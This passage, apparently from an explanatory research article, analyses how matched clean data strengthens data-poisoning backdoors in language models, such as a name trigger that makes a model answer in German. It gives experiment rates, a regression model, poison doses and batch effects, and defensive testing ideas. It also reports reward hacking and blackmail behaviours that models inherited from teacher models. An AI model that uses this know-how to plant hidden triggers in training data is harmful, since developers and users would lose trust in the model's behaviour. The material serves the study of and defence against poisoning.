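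The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the student gave no German answers. Replacing only half of the lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. In the bird experiment, general instructions had no effect. The most effective clean data gave the modern names of the same birds that appeared under archaic names in the poison. With 4% poison, Gemma showed the 19th-century persona 74.3% of the time when the clean data gave these modern names and 32.0% of the time when it gave names of other birds.

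Results for reward hacking were less clear-cut. The misalignment rate was 6.7% with poisoned data alone and 15.7% when matched clean tasks were added. With unmatched clean data, it was 9.7% for general instructions, 8.8% for coding instructions, 7.6% for science and logic questions and 6.0% for math problems. Unmatched data therefore raised the rate by at most three points, but these increases suggest that a loose match can sometimes be enough to strengthen misalignment.

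In the digit experiment, the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of clean digits from 0 to 4. The patch then worked on 6.2% of test digits, a smaller share than when they added no data.

Every fine-tuning run by Souly and colleagues included matched refusals, which provided this kind of contrast, so the runs can't show how well the poison would have worked without it.

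### A regression with two weights

In the poisoned lists, the trait always appears with both the name Michael and a request for numbers, so these examples can't show which of the two it belongs to. Clean examples contain the request without the trait, which rules out the request and leaves the name. The digits network is direct evidence of this ambiguity. Without clean digits in its training data, it labeled 83.5% of digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even when the patch was absent, because it had linked the label to the kind of digit. Adding clean digits moved the link to the patch.

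Clarke and colleagues describe this with ridge regression, a method that fits weights to data while penalizing large weights. In a simplified version, let *t* be the weight on the task and *g* the weight on the trigger. The trait has the value 1 in each of *p* poisoned examples and 0 in each of *n* clean ones. The regression predicts t + g for a poisoned example and t for a clean one. With equal penalties of 1 on both weights, it minimizes

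p × (1 - t - g)² + n × t² + t² + g²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives g = (n + 1) × t, and then, for any p above zero,

g = 1 / (1 + 1/p + 1/(n + 1))

With 100 examples in total, the weights are:

| Poisoned | Clean | Task weight | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

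The test questions mention Michael but don't ask for numbers, so only the trigger weight affects the answers. When all the data is poisoned, the trigger and the task always occur together, and the regression splits the trait evenly between them. Even ten clean examples show that the task doesn't produce the trait, so the regression moves nearly all the weight to the trigger. When there are only a few poisoned examples, they can't outweigh the penalty, and the trigger weight stays low.

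This version predicts half the trait with poison alone, but the student showed none of it. The model in *Homeopathic Learning* fixes this with unequal penalties, *a* on the task and *c* on the trigger:

g = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

The researchers assume that the network represents the task much more strongly than a single name, so it can fit the trait through the task with less change, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. The factor *q* measures how closely the clean data match the poison, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a trigger weight of 0.03 and a task weight of 0.96. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises the trigger weight to 0.76. The two trigger weights are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the match isn't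 evidence for it.

The location of the peak is a better test, because it doesn't depend much on those constants. In a fixed-total design, the formula puts it at a poisoned share of about

√q / (1 + √q)

which is 50% for perfectly matched data. The measured peaks for number lists, at 30–35%, require a *q* of about 0.2 to 0.3. Gemma's peak for bird names, at 8–15% poison, requires one of 0.03 or less, although the clean examples used the same requests in the same format. The regression explains why the curve rises and falls, but it doesn't predict where.

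The students' activations support the general idea. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had shifted them in the same direction as an instruction to answer in German. The instruction itself causes a shift of 736 on their scale. In a student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the shift was 100 for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names, too little to change the language of its answers. In a student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, the shift was 600 for Michael and close to zero for other names. They measured only one student of each type.

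Contrast is a less convincing explanation for the single-wish question, on which GPT-4o's conditional misalignment peaked at a middle share of insecure code. The good examples in the training data were ordinary chat, which doesn't closely resemble code. If 90% insecure code had left too little contrast, misbehavior should also have spread to ordinary prompts, but it hardly did.

### How much poison it takes

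Adding clean data does not strengthen the behavior when there are too few poisoned examples. Qwen gave no German answers after training on 100,000 clean lists and 400 poisoned ones. With the same number of clean lists, the rate of German answers at the end of training was 18% with 500 poisoned lists, 70% with 1,500 and 72% with 5,000.

The minimum depends on how many poisoned lists fall into each batch. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples, the backdoor failed in all nine runs. With batches of 256, which contain 1.3 poisoned lists on average, two of three runs reached 24%. Too much clean data can weaken the effect again because it leaves fewer poisoned lists in each batch. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, two runs peaked at 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but only at 0% and 2% with 200,000.

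In the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, nearly every poisoned document was the only one in its batch, and 250 were enough to teach the behavior. A document that switches to gibberish demonstrates the behavior directly, whereas a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of German. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* treats subliminal learning as the problem of recovering a signal from noisy data, so averaging several poisoned lists in one update may help.

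The lists don't have to be repeated, however. Students that saw 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones, each only once, reached 84%. Two sets of students that saw a tenth as many lists, ten times each, reached 72% and 77%. For this backdoor, the number of exposures seems to matter more than the number of distinct examples.

With enough poison, clean data may not be necessary at all. Gemma, trained only on poisoned lists, reached these rates of German answers to Michael at its best point in training:

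| Poisoned lists | German answers |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0% |
| 30,000 | 6% |
| 50,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 76% |
| 200,000 | 100% |

The model never answered anyone else in German, so it had linked the trait to the name without clean examples for contrast. The regression can't explain this, because with poisoned data alone its trigger weight stays near zero regardless of the number of examples. The regression also predicts that more of both kinds of data always strengthens the trait. But when the number lists came from a misaligned teacher, a student trained on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave misaligned answers to Michael 70% of the time, compared with only 26% for a student trained on 150,000 of each.

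The effect also doesn't occur with every kind of poison. Clarke and colleagues found no sign of it with openly risky financial advice. When they trained Qwen only on this advice, with an inoculation prompt, 200 examples were enough to produce a misalignment rate of at least 44% under that prompt. Adding clean data mainly removed the misbehavior from prompts without the trigger, as it did with the credential-leaking backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues studied. Homeopathic learning seems to occur only when the model learns little or nothing from the poison alone.

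Apart from the digits network, the evidence comes from two small language models and data that the researchers built for these experiments. Nearly all the runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning itself to this method. Clarke and colleagues also did nine runs in which they trained all of Gemma's weights. All nine learned to answer Michael in German, which counts against that explanation, but six later lost the behavior completely. Nobody has tested the effect in pretraining or with full fine-tuning of larger models.

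### Testing suspicious data

Training a model only on a suspicious dataset can miss a backdoor that appears when clean data are added, even though dilution would be expected to make the data safer. Training on as many as 100,000 of the number lists alone produced almost no German, while training on 5,000 of them mixed with clean lists produced a reliable backdoor. Reading the lists wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either, because they contain only numbers.

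A better test would mix the suspicious examples with similar clean ones at several doses, then compare the model's behavior on prompts with and without features that only the suspicious examples share, such as a name, a template or a system prompt. Testers may not need to guess the trigger exactly. In the reward-hacking experiment, a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention grading raised misalignment to 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

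Developers could also combine poison and contrast by accident. They sometimes train a model on the output of several specialized models. If one of these has an unnoticed trait, its output could act as the poison, the subject it specializes in as the trigger, and the other models' output as the contrast. The new model might then show the trait only on that subject. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that subliminal learning can pass on a backdoor and a tendency to hack, although the result depends heavily on the setup.

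Filtering out training examples can also fail to remove an unwanted behavior. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied two behaviors that a model had picked up from the model that wrote its training answers: confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these behaviors, but deleting the prompts did not. Replacement may work better because, besides removing the original answer, it shows the model a better answer to the same prompt.

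Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal where data came from before mixing sources, but haven't tested this. Another possible remedy, based on the simplified regression, is to add clean examples that contain the trigger. With 30 poisoned and 70 ordinary clean examples, the trigger weight is 0.95. Adding 10 examples that have the trigger but not the trait lowers it to 0.72, and adding 30 lowers it to 0.49. With 30 added, about half of the examples with the trigger are poisoned, so the result is consistent with the explanation suggested earlier for backdoors. This remedy has worked at least once, against the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied.
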